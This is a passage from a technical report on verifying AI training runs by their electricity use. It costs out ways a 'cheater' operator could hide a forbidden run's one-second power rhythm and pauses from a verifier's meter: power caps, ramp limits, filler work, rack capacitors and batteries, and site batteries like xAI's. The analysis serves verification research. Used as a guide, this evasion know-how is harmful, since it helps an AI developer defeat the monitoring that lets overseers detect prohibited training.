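The companies' figures overstate the cost of hiding in one respect, though, because a large training site has to satisfy its utility whether or not it has anything to conceal. Suppose the utility lets the example run's power vary by no more than 10 MW, as in Choukse and colleagues' example. The operator must then fill the dips to 90 MW anyway, which costs $1.2 million in electricity. Filling the last 10 MW costs only another $0.6 million. If filling to 90 MW slows training about as much as filling the dips completely, an honest operator would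 also have spent most of the $8 million to $12 million.

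## Throughput lost to power caps and ramp limits

A power cap flattens a run's power draw by limiting its peaks, whereas a power floor and filler work raise its dips. A cap wastes no electricity, but it slows the GPUs, and machine time is more expensive than electricity. Ramp limits also reduce throughput, mostly when a run starts or recovers from a failure.

### Why a cap takes less speed than power

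When a GPU reaches its power cap, its controller slows the clock that drives the arithmetic units until the draw is within the cap. A slower clock can run at a lower voltage, so power falls faster than speed. The last watts below a chip's rated power therefore add the least speed.

The cap also barely slows some parts of the work. *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (Colangelo, Dawson et al., 2026) reports that different power caps on NVIDIA's H200 lowered its arithmetic clock but barely changed its memory clock. A calculation that spends much of its time waiting for memory therefore loses little speed. Communication doesn't slow down either, as long as the GPUs draw less than the cap while they exchange gradients.

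In synchronous training, the operator has to cap every GPU equally. Ardestani and colleagues point out that cutting power deeply on a few GPUs slows the job more than spreading the same total cut across all of them.

### Measured losses

*AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), a study from a university computing center in Erlangen, Germany, measured the speed of pretraining the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3 8B on four GPUs at a time. Ardestani and colleagues give figures for the GB200, and two of those figures come from simulations of large pretraining jobs.

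| GPU | Change in power limit | Cut in power limit | Throughput lost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W to 400 W | 43% | 18% | measured |
| H200 | 700 W to 600 W | 14% | 7% | measured |
| H200 | 700 W to 400 W | 43% | 35% | measured |
| GB200 | 1,200 W to 1,000 W | 17% | 5% | simulated |
| GB200 | 1,200 W to 900 W | 25% | 12% | simulated |
| GB200 | 1,020 W to 960 W | 6% | 2–3% | reported by Meta |

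When capped at 400 W, the H100 loses about half as much throughput as the H200, probably because its memory delivers data at half the rate. Its arithmetic units already spend more time waiting for data, so slowing them matters less. Even on a matrix multiplication benchmark, which is almost entirely arithmetic, each extra 100 W between 500 and 700 W made the H100 and H200 only about 10 percent faster (*Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, 2026).

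The last row of the table shows Meta's increase in its power limit from 960 to 1,020 W, which raised performance by about 2 to 3 percent on the workloads it expected to run. Meta raised the limit after measuring its racks' power under a benchmark model and finding that they had power to spare. It had started low because its site had a fixed power supply. In its simulations, a limit of 1,000 W let the site hold enough extra GPUs to raise total throughput by 9 percent. Capping a cluster is therefore ordinary, so a verifier could not treat the cap itself as suspicious.

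The simulations also suggest that deeper caps lose more speed for each watt saved. Lowering the cap from 1,200 to 1,000 W cuts power by 17 percent and speed by 5 percent, but lowering it from 1,000 to 900 W cuts power by another 10 percent and speed by more than 7 percent. GB200 memory bandwidth held steady down to about 1,000 W but was 15 percent lower at 800 W.

Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues made the broadest set of measurements, covering 131 training runs on up to 32 H200s at caps between 200 and 700 W. For each job, they divided the share of power removed by the share of throughput lost and averaged the result over the caps. The median ratio was 1.27 for dense models, which use all their parameters for every word, and 1.43 for mixture-of-experts models in pretraining, which use only some of them. At those ratios, removing 10 percent of the power reduces throughput by 7 to 8 percent.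 No job lost a larger share of throughput than of power.

These ratios are less favorable than most rows of the table, partly because they include caps as low as 200 W. When the team left out the 300 and 400 W caps, the ratio rose for all but one of the eight-GPU jobs, which again suggests that mild caps lose less throughput per watt saved. Each run lasted 30 minutes and covered only GPU power. The team works for Emerald AI, which sells software for adjusting the power use of data centers, so it has an interest in showing that training can use less power with little loss of throughput.

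An operator can also adjust the clock separately for each small piece of the calculation. According to *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026), this cut the energy use of a GPT-3 training run by up to 14.6 percent and slowed it by 0.6 percent. On the example run, the electricity saved would be worth more than the lost time. But the savings come from lowering power when the arithmetic units are mostly idle, which could deepen the swings in power draw.

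### Capping the example run

If, as before, the GPUs account for 70 MW of the example run's 100 MW peak and everything else holds steady, removing the top 10 MW means cutting GPU power by 14 percent. The same cut, from 700 to 600 W, reduced the H200's speed by 7.4 percent. Only the compute phase slows down, so the cycle grows from 1 second to about 1.056 seconds and the run takes five days longer. After subtracting the electricity saved by the lower peak, the cap costs about $9.5 million. In Meta's simulation, cutting power by 17 percent reduced speed by 5 percent. At that rate, the run would take about three days longer and the cap would cost about $5 million.

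Using filler to raise the low points of the power draw by the same 10 MW takes $0.6 million of electricity. For a cheater who uses the GB200's power floor and needs to close the remaining gap, filler would therefore be much cheaper than the cap, unless it slows training. If it slows training by 3 percent, as Meta's may, the total cost is about $8 million, between the two estimates for the cap. But for that price the filler removes the whole 30 MW swing, while the cap removes only a third of it.

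Removing the whole swing with a cap means holding GPU power at 57 percent of its peak, or 400 W on a 700 W chip:

| Speed lost at 400 W | Longer run | Net cost |
|---|---|---|
| 18% (as on the H100) | 14 days | $25 million |
| 35% (as on the H200) | 33 days | $67 million |

The second figure is about a third of the cost of the undisguised run. A run with deeper dips would need a still lower cap, and below some level the GPUs would barely work. Capping makes sense for a cheater who wants to shave off a few megawatts, but flattening a run completely this way is very expensive.

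### Emerald AI's trial in Phoenix

Power caps appear to reduce throughput less in reports of flexible data centers, which cut their power when the grid is short. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of Emerald AI's software on 256 of NVIDIA's older A100 GPUs in an Oracle data center in Phoenix. On two days in May 2025, the software reduced the cluster's power by 25 percent for three hours, and every job stayed within the slowdown its users had agreed to accept. Staff of NVIDIA and the local utility, Salt River Project, co-wrote the paper, and NVIDIA's venture arm has invested in Emerald AI (NVIDIA, *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress*), so the vendor and its partners were reporting on their own test.

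Users could agree to let a job lose up to 10, 25 or 50 percent of its throughput over several hours, or none. All pretraining jobs had the 50 percent allowance, and live inference had none. On one of the two days, the software capped GPU power and paused some jobs. On the other, it paused jobs or gave them fewer GPUs, without using caps. When the team tested caps separately, pretraining slowed more at mid-range power levels than fine-tuning or inference did.

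Emerald AI's later trial in London worked the same way. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a cluster of 96 newer GPUs cut its power draw by about 30 percent within 40 seconds of a surprise request. High-priority jobs kept nearly all their throughput because the software capped or delayed lower-priority ones.

A cheater running one synchronous job across a whole site has no lower-priority jobs to pause, so the entire power cut has to come from the forbidden run. If a power cap alone made the 25 percent cut, the run would lose about 12 percent of its speed according to Meta's simulation, or 20 percent at the median ratio for dense models. Neither trial tried to remove the one-second rhythm in power draw. A run at 75 percent power still alternates between compute and communication phases, with a smaller swing in power between them.

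### What utilities ask for

Utilities limit ramps because generators can't follow sudden changes in load. NVIDIA says generators need between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise. A sudden fall is also a problem because generators briefly produce more power than customers are using. In July 2026, more than 3 GW of data center load disconnected after a line fault in Northern Virginia, according to Mughees and colleagues. It was the largest such event on record, and it raised the voltage across the region.

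In the Phoenix trial, for example, the utility's terms required the cluster to reduce its power gradually over 15 minutes, return just as gradually, and then stay below its earlier level to avoid a new peak when the event ended. These terms covered a temporary reduction and were not a standing condition of connection. If the same pace applied to the example run at all times, its power could change by only about 1.5 MW a minute, and climbing from 20 MW at idle to 100 MW would take 53 minutes.

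In an emergency, the grid needs sites to cut their load quickly. The London trial included requests with no warning, and the cluster once cut 40 percent of its load in about a minute. A utility may therefore want a site that can reduce its power draw quickly on request but increases it slowly.

NVIDIA's GB300 racks limit how fast power rises at the start of a job and falls at the end. At the start, a controller caps every GPU's power at a low level, then raises the cap in steps at a rate the grid can tolerate. At the end, software tracks a running average of each GPU's power. When the average has fallen to idle, the chip's power burner holds the draw constant in case the work resumes. If it does, the burner stops at once, and otherwise it lowers the power gradually. The GB200 has similar ramp settings, but Santiago Grijalva, an electrical engineer at Georgia Tech, told the trade publication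 Utility Dive that NVIDIA's solution is limited to its high-end systems. A cheater with H100s would have to reproduce it in software.

Ramp limits do little to hide the one-second power cycle. Suppose the example run's power took a tenth of a second to climb from 70 to 100 MW in every cycle, with output rising in proportion to power. Each cycle would lose 15 milliseconds of work, which adds up to about $3 million over the run. The power swings would be less abrupt, but their size and timing would stay the same.

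### The cost of ramping after every failure

A ramp matters more after an interruption, when power has to climb all the way back from idle. If output rises in proportion to power, a linear ramp loses half its duration in full-power work, so a 10-minute ramp loses 5 minutes and a 10-second ramp loses 5 seconds. With eight restarts a day, 10-minute ramps lose 40 minutes, or 2.8 percent of the day, and 10-second ramps lose 40 seconds, or about 0.05 percent.

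Eight interruptions a day matches Meta's experience with Llama 3. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), which draws on Meta's 2024 report, that run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or 7.8 a day. Newer clusters fail less often for their size. Meta's *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs to a server, that is about nine a day for the whole job.

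The example run is larger than either job. If it used 76,000 H100s, it would have about 22 interruptions a day at the smaller job's rate. It could have many more, because Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. Scaled down to 76,000 GPUs, that is about 61 a day, nearly three times as many.

| Restarts a day | Source of the rate | Time lost to 10-second ramps | Time lost to 10-minute ramps | Cost of 10-minute ramps |
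|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs | 0.05% | 2.8% | $5.6 million |
| 22 | Meta's 32,000-GPU job, scaled up | 0.13% | 7.6% | $16 million |
| 61 | Meta's 100,000-GPU estimate, scaled down | 0.35% | 21% | $53 million |

Ramps of 15 minutes, as in Phoenix, would reduce throughput by 4.2 percent at eight restarts a day and 11 percent at 22. At 61 restarts a day, a failure would come every 24 minutes. Since recovery can take 10 minutes at Meta's largest scale, the next failure would often come before the ramp finished. No operator could train at that scale if its power draw dropped to idle and ramped up slowly after every failure.

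### Paying in energy instead

The operator can avoid the ramp by using filler or the chip's burner to hold the power up until training resumes. Holding the example run at 100 MW instead of an idle 20 MW costs about $128 a minute in electricity, while a minute of lost machine time costs about $1,370. A 10-minute ramp, which wastes five minutes of machine time, costs as much as holding the power up for 53 minutes.

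Most recoveries are much shorter than that. *MoFa* (2025), a model for predicting how long pretraining runs take, gives an average recovery time of 141 seconds when only the failed process has to restart and 307 seconds when the whole job does. Holding power for 307 seconds costs about $655. At 22 interruptions a day for 90 days, the total is $1.3 million, compared with $16 million for 10-minute ramps.

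If the utility accepts 10-second ramps, each ramp wastes only about $110 of machine time, so an honest operator would find it cheaper to let the power fall than to hold it steady. A cheater would still have to pay for the filler, because a drop of 80 MW that lasts five minutes is visible on almost any meter. A site that falls to idle all at once, many times a day, looks like one large job rather than thousands of independent requests.

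Holding power can also delay recovery. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues found that Meta's own power smoother added a 45-second stall after a failure. On the example run, each stall would waste about $1,000, more than the cost of the electricity for holding power through a five-minute interruption. They later devised a way to prevent the stall but had not yet confirmed that it works at full scale.

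The same paper describes how Meta made interruptions smaller by splitting its job into 12 groups of 8,192 GPUs, each training a complete copy of the model, so that the other 11 could continue while one recovered. A failure still stopped every GPU for about three minutes, but for the rest of a 10-minute recovery only a twelfth of the cluster was idle. On the example run, this would cut the cost of the electricity needed to hide a 10-minute recovery from about $1,280 to $460. An honest operator would want this design anyway, because Meta estimates that it raises the share of time spent training on 100,000 GPUs from 44 to 80 percent.

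## Energy storage inside the rack

Batteries or capacitors beside the GPUs can flatten a run's power draw without slowing the chips, because the GPUs still draw whatever they need at each moment. The only extra electricity used is what the storage loses as heat.

### Storage for the one-second rhythm

The example run, on a 100 MW cluster, draws 91 MW on average. While the GPUs communicate, it needs only 70 MW, so the storage absorbs the other 21 MW for 0.3 seconds. While they compute, it needs 100 MW, and the storage supplies 9 MW for 0.7 seconds. Each amount is 6.3 megajoules, or 1.75 kWh, which is about 17 cents' worth of electricity.

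For any run with peak power *P* and cycle length *T* that computes for a share *r* of each cycle and falls to a fraction *l* of its peak for the rest, the energy to store is:

*r*(1 − *r*)(1 − *l*)*PT*

If the example run's power fell by 80 percent instead of 30, the run would need 4.7 kWh of storage. A two-second cycle would double the storage needed in either case, but even that would be tiny compared with a grid battery.

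Power is the harder requirement. To absorb 21 MW, a 1.75 kWh battery would have to charge from empty to full in 0.3 seconds, which no battery can do. According to *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026), lithium iron phosphate cells, the usual type in large storage systems, can charge from empty to full in as little as six minutes. A battery that absorbs 21 MW at that rate must hold 2.1 MWh, 1,200 times the energy it handles in each cycle.

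Capacitors charge much faster but hold little energy. Even supercapacitors, a high-capacity type, store only about 0.2 watt-hours per liter, according to the same paper. Still, the whole cluster would need less than 9 cubic meters of them to cover one cycle of the example run. With either kind of storage, the electronics that move power in and out must handle 21 MW. The cost therefore depends on those electronics and on how many cycles the storage survives, and hardly at all on how much energy it holds.

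Storing energy in the rack wastes little of it. Lithium iron phosphate batteries return 93 to 98 percent of the energy put into them. The energy also passes through a converter twice, and Mughees and colleagues cite an efficiency of about 98 percent for modern 10 kW converters. If the full round trip returns 90 percent, storage wastes an average of 0.63 MW on the example run. Over 90 days that is 1.4 GWh, which costs about $130,000, compared with $1.9 million for filler work.

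### Storage for pauses

Hiding a pause takes far more storage than smoothing one cycle. NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* puts a rack's idle draw at around 30 percent of its peak. If the example run stopped for one minute and fell to 30 MW, the storage would have to absorb 61 MW for 60 seconds to keep the metered power at 91 MW. That is about 1 MWh, or 580 times the energy for one cycle. A job restart of 307 seconds, the average in MoFa's model, would take 5.2 MWh.

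At 0.2 watt-hours per liter, supercapacitors for the one-minute pause would fill about 5,000 cubic meters. A battery that charges fast enough to absorb 61 MW must hold at least 6 MWh, which is enough for a pause of several minutes. *A Phased Development Framework* reports that a single shipping container can now hold 6 MWh of batteries.

The storage also has to discharge the energy before the next pause. At 22 interruptions a day, the example run would pause about every 65 minutes. Discharging 5.2 MWh in that time would lower the metered draw by nearly 5 MW until the next pause, so the facility meter reading would drift slowly instead of falling suddenly.

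Engineers often use one kind of storage for fast power changes and another for slow ones. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) combines supercapacitors for fast changes with batteries for slow ones, because batteries are less suited to rapid cycling and supercapacitors run out of energy during slow changes. NVIDIA recommends capacitors or supercapacitors near the racks for changes lasting milliseconds to seconds, and large batteries at the utility connection for changes lasting seconds to minutes.

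### The capacitors in NVIDIA's GB300 power shelves

The electrolytic capacitors in the GB300's power supplies store 65 joules per GPU to handle fast changes in power draw. They fill about half of each unit's volume, so the maker, LITEON, shrank the other electronics to fit them in. NVIDIA compared the new supplies with the old ones by measuring a power shelf in a GB200 rack while it trained a Megatron language model. The new supplies cut the peak power drawn from the grid by 30 percent and largely removed the rapid fluctuations. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Starts to Tackle GPU Power Smoothing with the NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, the graph shows similar power going to the computers in both cases, so the improvement came from the supplies and not from a change in the workload.

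The 30 percent reduction can't apply to the example run, because storage can lower a peak only as far as the average, which in that run is just 9 percent below the peak. NVIDIA's test job must have had much deeper or longer dips, such as a fall of 80 percent for at least three-eighths of each cycle. NVIDIA doesn't give the model's size or the cycle's length.

The capacitors are also too small for the example run. Supermicro lists its GB300 rack with 72 GPUs and 132 kW of power supplies, and GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives a rack draw of up to 140 kW. On those figures, a 100 MW cluster has 51,000 to 55,000 GPUs, whose capacitors hold 3.3 to 3.5 megajoules in total, little more than half of the 6.3 megajoules needed.

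If the capacitors could use all of that energy in every cycle, they would shrink the swing from 30 MW to 13 or 14 MW. The GB200's power floor, at its highest setting, leaves a swing of 10 MW. But the capacitors waste much less electricity, and a cheater could combine them with filler work. Filling the remaining dips would cost $0.8 million to $0.9 million, less than half as much as filling the original ones.

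Deeper dips would fill the capacitors sooner. If power fell by 80 percent, the storage would have to absorb 56 MW and would be full after about 60 milliseconds, which Jensen and colleagues also give as the longest fluctuation the shelves can handle. The capacitors are better suited to faster cycles. Mughees and colleagues describe communication phases that repeat every 25 to 50 milliseconds, and smoothing these takes at most a twentieth of the energy needed for a one-second cycle of the same shape.

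### EasyRider

Jensen and colleagues built EasyRider to handle slower changes than the capacitors can. Their prototype, described in April 2026, delivers up to 10 kW at 400 volts and would sit between a rack and the cable that supplies its row. It contains a filter made of capacitors and inductors, a regulator that holds the rack's voltage steady, and a lithium iron phosphate battery of about 7.4 kWh. The filter removes only the fastest fluctuations, and the battery smooths the slower ones.

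Sensors measure the current flowing to the rack, and analog circuits make the battery supply or absorb the difference whenever it changes. A battery that waits for a software command would be too slow to smooth a power draw that rises and falls every second, because rack monitoring can take up to a second to notice a change.

The prototype limits changes in the power drawn from the supply to 10 percent of its rated power per second. It stayed within this limit when Jensen and colleagues tested it on an electronic load that replayed power traces, including the one Microsoft published from its production run. If one unit fails, only one rack loses its smoothing, whereas a crash of the filler can stop the whole training job. In the example run, a failed unit on a 132 kW rack would expose a swing of about 40 kW.

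In a separate test on two old graphics cards, EasyRider used 19 percent less energy than filler work. But the test was short and the filler needed a 41-second warm-up, so the saving would be smaller on a 90-day run. Jensen and colleagues don't report how much energy the prototype loses. All the rack's power passes through the prototype's regulator, so even a 1 percent loss there would cost the example run another $190,000, more than the estimated cost of losses in the battery.

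*Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, September 2026) describes the circuits in more detail. Its active filter is the same 10 kW prototype under a different name, so its results don't independently confirm EasyRider's. The paper adds a comparison between the measured power and a simple mathematical model of the filter, and the two agree closely. The model can be used to estimate what a facility meter would record if every rack in a cluster had such a unit.

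### What EasyRider would leave on the meter

The supply power moves toward the rack's power at 10 percent of the gap between them per second. In the example run, the supply power is about 91 MW when the racks drop to 70 MW, a gap of 21 MW. The supply power therefore falls by 2.1 MW per second, or 0.63 MW over the 0.3-second dip, and rises by the same amount during the compute phase. EasyRider would reduce the 30 MW swing to 0.63 MW.

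This is a reduction of about 98 percent, but a verifier could still find the ripple. If the cadence stayed steady, an hour of averaging would cut the 5 MW of random variation assumed earlier to less than 0.1 MW, so the ripple would be at least six times as large. Jensen and colleagues designed their test to limit fluctuations faster than two cycles per second, so it didn't target the example run's slower cadence.

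EasyRider smooths slow power swings less than fast ones. By the same model, it would reduce the 22-second swings in Microsoft's trace only to about a third of their size. It would not hide pauses either, because the supply power takes about 30 seconds to settle at a new level. A one-minute stop would appear on the meter as a slope down to idle and a slope back up.

A slower filter would leave a smaller ripple but need more storage. The battery must be able to absorb energy equal to the largest possible drop in power divided by the rate at which the supply adjusts. For the example run, a drop from 100 to 20 MW with the supply adjusting at 10 percent per second requires 800 megajoules of storage, or 222 kWh. At a tenth of that rate, the run would need 2.2 MWh of storage, and the ripple would shrink to about 0.06 MW.

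Some grids already require changes this slow. *A Phased Development Framework* lists grid operators' limits for large loads, including 60 MW per minute in Denmark. EasyRider's limit would let the example run's power draw change ten times as fast, by up to 600 MW per minute. An honest operator who used rack batteries to meet the Danish limit would leave only the smaller ripple. An hour of averaging could miss that ripple, but a full day might reveal it if the cadence held steady throughout.

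### What 7.8 million cycles do to the storage

A power swing that repeats every second charges and discharges the storage 7.8 million times in 90 days. Makers commonly rate lithium iron phosphate batteries for several thousand full cycles, and supercapacitors for around a million. Those ratings assume that each cycle uses most of the capacity, so they don't imply that either would wear out within days or weeks if the cycles are shallower.

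The larger the battery, the smaller the share of its capacity each cycle uses. Over 90 days, the example run would pass 13.6 GWh through the storage. Batteries sized in the same proportion as the EasyRider prototype would hold 74 MWh across the whole cluster, and the run's 7.8 million small cycles would add up to 184 full ones. If rated for 4,000 full cycles, they could hide more than 20 such runs. The smallest battery that could absorb 21 MW would hold 2.1 MWh. It would go through nearly 6,500 full cycles in a single run and probably wear out before the end.

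Jensen and colleagues modeled the aging of their battery on real power traces. They estimated that it would lose a fifth of its capacity in about 60 years with a trace from H100s, and in about a decade with deeper and more frequent swings. The average load of the example run lies between those two cases.

These estimates come from an aging model, and nobody has yet run such a battery in a rack for several years. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of data center storage, warns that frequent shallow cycling can speed up aging. It recommends a moderately oversized battery, which the prototype has. The active filter paper says that battery life needs further experiments. Still, even the lower estimate is much longer than the useful life of a cheater's GPUs.

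Makers usually rate the life of electrolytic capacitors, like those in the GB300, in hours at a maximum temperature, often between 2,000 and 10,000 hours. Heat from repeated charging shortens that life. A common rule of thumb is that life doubles for every 10 degrees Celsius below the maximum, so a 5,000-hour capacitor kept 40 degrees below its limit would last about 80,000 hours, or nine years. NVIDIA gives no expected life for the capacitors in its shelves.

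### What storage costs per megawatt

No maker appears to publish a price for this kind of rack storage, and NVIDIA doesn't say how much the capacitors add to the price of a GB300 rack. The best public figure is for the EasyRider prototype, whose parts cost about $3,500, including some testing expenses. That is $350,000 per megawatt, or just over 1 percent of the cost of the computing hardware it would serve. A factory could probably make it for less, but the figure leaves out labor and installation.

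Component prices suggest a much lower cost. *A Phased Development Framework* gives $40 to $60 per kWh for lithium iron phosphate storage and $150 to $250 per kW for power conversion, though the conversion price is for superconducting storage, a different technology. The example run needs 21 MW of conversion, which would cost $3.2 million to $5.3 million. Batteries with the same ratio of power to capacity as the prototype's would hold 8.75 MWh and cost another $350,000 to $525,000. The total is about $35,000 to $58,000 per megawatt of peak power. The batteries would probably need replacing after two or three runs, but they are cheaper than the conversion equipment.

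The table counts 24 percent of the purchase price per year, the rate Epoch AI uses for servers, which comes to about 6 percent for a 90-day run.

| Method | Purchase price | Share for a 90-day run | Electricity wasted | Total for the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler work, with no slowdown | none | none | $1.9 million | $1.9 million |
| Rack batteries at the prototype's price | $35 million | $2.1 million | $0.3 million | $2.4 million |
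| Rack batteries at component prices | $3.5–5.8 million | $0.2–0.3 million | $0.1 million | $0.3–0.5 million |

At the prototype's price, storage costs slightly more than filler that doesn't slow training. Filler that slows training by 3 percent costs $8.0 million, more than three times as much as storage. The comparison assumes that the cheater keeps using the storage for years. If the cheater used it for only one run and couldn't resell it, the full $35 million would add about 18 percent to the cost of the run.

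An operator might recover some of the storage's cost. NVIDIA points out that a site with a lower peak can fit more racks into the same power supply. The example run's peak would fall by 9 MW, which is worth $126 million at Epoch AI's estimate of $14 million per megawatt for everything other than computing hardware. The real saving would be smaller, because cooling and much of the other equipment depend more on average power than on brief peaks. But about 28 percent of the $126 million would pay for the storage at the prototype's price.

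Many sites also have batteries already. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* notes that the batteries in backup power systems sit idle for more than 99 percent of their lives. According to the active filter paper, future racks will likely carry substantial backup storage, which could also smooth the power draw if the operator kept enough charge in reserve for an outage.

Older clusters would be harder to equip. EasyRider is designed for racks that receive direct current at 400 or 800 volts, while most data centers today supply their racks with alternating current. Jensen and colleagues say it could go into existing buildings with suitable conversion equipment, but they haven't built that version. NVIDIA is offering its new power supplies for GB200 and GB300 racks, but not for the H100. A cheater with H100s would need a custom design for every rack or a battery elsewhere on the site.

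## Site batteries at xAI's Colossus

A battery on a site's supply cable can flatten the power draw of any cluster, including one made of H100 racks that have no room for their own storage. The largest example is at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which trains its Grok models at Colossus, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, and Colossus 2, a newer group of data centers in Memphis and Southaven, Mississippi. xAI has installed Megapacks there, which are container-sized lithium-ion batteries that Tesla, another of Musk's companies, makes mainly for electricity grids. By the middle of 2026, xAI had spent about $1 billion with Tesla, apparently almost all of it on these batteries.

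### What xAI bought

The first batch of Tesla Megapack batteries was running by May 2025. The Greater Memphis Chamber, a local business association, announced in *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) that xAI had connected 150 MW of Megapacks at the first site, alongside a new substation that supplied another 150 MW from the grid. Teslarati, in *xAI receives more Tesla Megapacks for Colossus 2*, puts this batch at about 156 units and reports 168 more for Colossus 2. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, places the 168 units at the first site instead and gives their power as 324 MW.

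The two batches seem to be different versions of Tesla's Megapack 2 XL, which stores about 3.9 MWh per unit. Tesla has sold one version that discharges over four hours and another that discharges over two, which would match the first batch's power of just under 1 MW per unit and the second's 1.9 MW. On that basis, the first batch holds about 610 MWh and the second about 655 MWh.

Tesla North's *xAI Taps $375M in Tesla Megapacks to Power Colossus II* (2025) reported that Colossus 2 would also get Megapacks, worth more than $375 million. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. In its *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its stock market listing, SpaceX claims the first "gigawatt-scale" Megapack installation. It uses that term for about one gigawatt or more of power, so the claim doesn't specify how much energy the batteries store.

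The spending is better documented than the equipment. Electrek's *SpaceX’s xAI just bought another $269M of Tesla Megapacks* quotes the prospectus on purchases up to April 2026, and Sina Finance's *SpaceX has purchased $329 million worth of Tesla industrial-grade energy storage equipment* (2026) reports those in the second quarter. The table compares these purchases with SpaceX's capital spending on AI, using figures from Eka's *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1* (2026) and Fortune (2026).

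| Period | xAI's purchases from Tesla | Capital spending on AI | Purchases as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $191 million | – | – |
| 2025 | $506 million | $12.7 billion | 4.0% |
| January–March 2026 | $34 million | $7.7 billion | 0.4% |
| April–June 2026 | $295 million | $15.8 billion | 1.9% |

The total is $1.03 billion. The prospectus describes the 2024 and 2025 amounts as "goods and services", so they may include a little besides batteries, although The Star's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links* (2026) attributes the whole $506 million to Megapacks. Tesla (2025) records $430 million in revenue from xAI's Megapack purchases that year in its annual report. The sums probably differ because the two companies count a sale at different times.

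Tesla also reports that those Megapacks cost it $285 million, which leaves a gross margin of 34 percent. The margin across its whole energy business was 30 percent, so xAI doesn't seem to have received a discount for its ties to Tesla. The price xAI paid is therefore a fair guide to what another American buyer would pay.

### Backup, scarce grid power and smoothing

xAI had three possible reasons to buy the batteries, and only one of them is flattening. The Chamber's announcement mentions backup. The batteries would carry the site through outages and through demand response events, when a utility asks large customers to take less power from the grid at times of peak demand.

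A second reason was the shortage of grid power. In July 2024 the site had only 8 MW, according to the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, and its substation could deliver no more than 50 MW. Batteries can't fill the gap for long, because they need power to recharge. The first batch would be empty after four hours at 150 MW. Gas turbines made up the difference, and The Next Web reports that xAI plans to spend $2.8 billion on more of them.

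The batteries did help with the shortage indirectly. SemiAnalysis considers xAI's promise to take part in demand response "key" to getting 150 MW from the grid less than a year after asking. With batteries, a site can keep that promise without stopping its GPUs.

Lockwood and Sina Finance both describe smoothing as a use of the Megapacks, and Sina Finance adds that power peaks can overwhelm the site's generators. This is a real risk for a site that runs on turbines, because fossil fuel generators can change their output by only 5 to 50 MW per minute, according to SemiAnalysis, while the example run's power changes by 30 MW twice a second. Something other than the generators has to absorb most of that change.

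xAI doesn't appear to have published a power trace from either site, so outsiders can't tell how flat the batteries make the draw. The evidence for smoothing at Colossus consists of descriptions and purchase records, which show what an operator will pay but not how well the smoothed draw would hide a training run from a verifier's meter.

### What a site battery adds to rack storage

Storage in the racks can smooth the one-second power swings, but with the capacitors or the EasyRider prototype, a long pause would still show on the meter. A site battery can hold the metered draw steady through a checkpoint, a restart or a repair.

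In the example run with 22 interruptions a day, each lasting 307 seconds, the GPUs would be idle for 7.8 percent of the day. If the site falls to 20 MW each time, its average draw over the day is 85.5 MW instead of 91 MW. A large enough battery could keep the metered draw near that average all day, charging during the pauses and discharging slightly the rest of the time. Each pause would put 5.6 MWh into the battery. Failures come at random, sometimes several in an hour, so the battery needs room for much more energy than one pause supplies.

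The site battery can also replace slow ramps in GPU power. At the pace of the Phoenix trial, grid power would take 53 minutes to climb back to 100 MW, but the GPUs could return to full power immediately while the battery supplied the 36 MWh difference. At the end of the run, the battery could spread the drop in grid power to idle over an hour or two.

SemiAnalysis reports that Tesla claims its batteries can respond within milliseconds, but a site battery must detect a change before it can correct it. If that took 50 milliseconds, the example run would show a 30 MW dip of that length at the start of every communication phase. Averaged over half a second, the dip is 3 MW, ten times what a filler with a 5-millisecond delay would leave. An operator might therefore want storage in the racks to handle the fast swings and a site battery to handle the pauses.

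A rack battery is inside the building, so a meter on the building's supply records power that is already flat. A site battery usually stands outdoors, between the grid connection and the data halls, so a verifier who could clamp a meter onto the cable between the battery and a hall would see the run's full swings.

### Grid battery prices in 2025 and 2026

BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, publishes the standard survey of battery system prices. Its world average for a complete system in 2025 was $117 per kWh, down 31 percent in a year, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Battery storage system prices continue to fall sharply* (2025). The survey leaves out the cost of installation and grid connection, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Behind the numbers*, which covers the previous edition. The average also includes China, where batteries are much cheaper than in the United States.

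SemiAnalysis takes its battery prices from a June 2024 report by the investment bank Lazard, which estimated that an installed 100 MW battery in the US would cost $38 million to $80 million if it lasts two hours, and $76 million to $157 million if it lasts four.

xAI's purchases fit within Lazard's range. If the $191 million from 2024 paid for the first batch of about 610 MWh, the price was about $310 per kWh. If the whole $1.03 billion bought one gigawatt of four-hour batteries, it was about $256. Neither match between money and equipment is certain. The two estimates are close enough, though, to make $250 per kWh a reasonable price for an American site now that batteries have become cheaper.

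| Source of the price | Per kWh | Per kW, two-hour battery | Per kW, four-hour battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, 2025, before installation | $117 | $234 | $468 |
| Lazard, 2024, installed | $190–400 | $380–800 | $760–1,570 |
| Working price from xAI's purchases | $250 | $500 | $1,000 |

### Why a power battery holds so much energy

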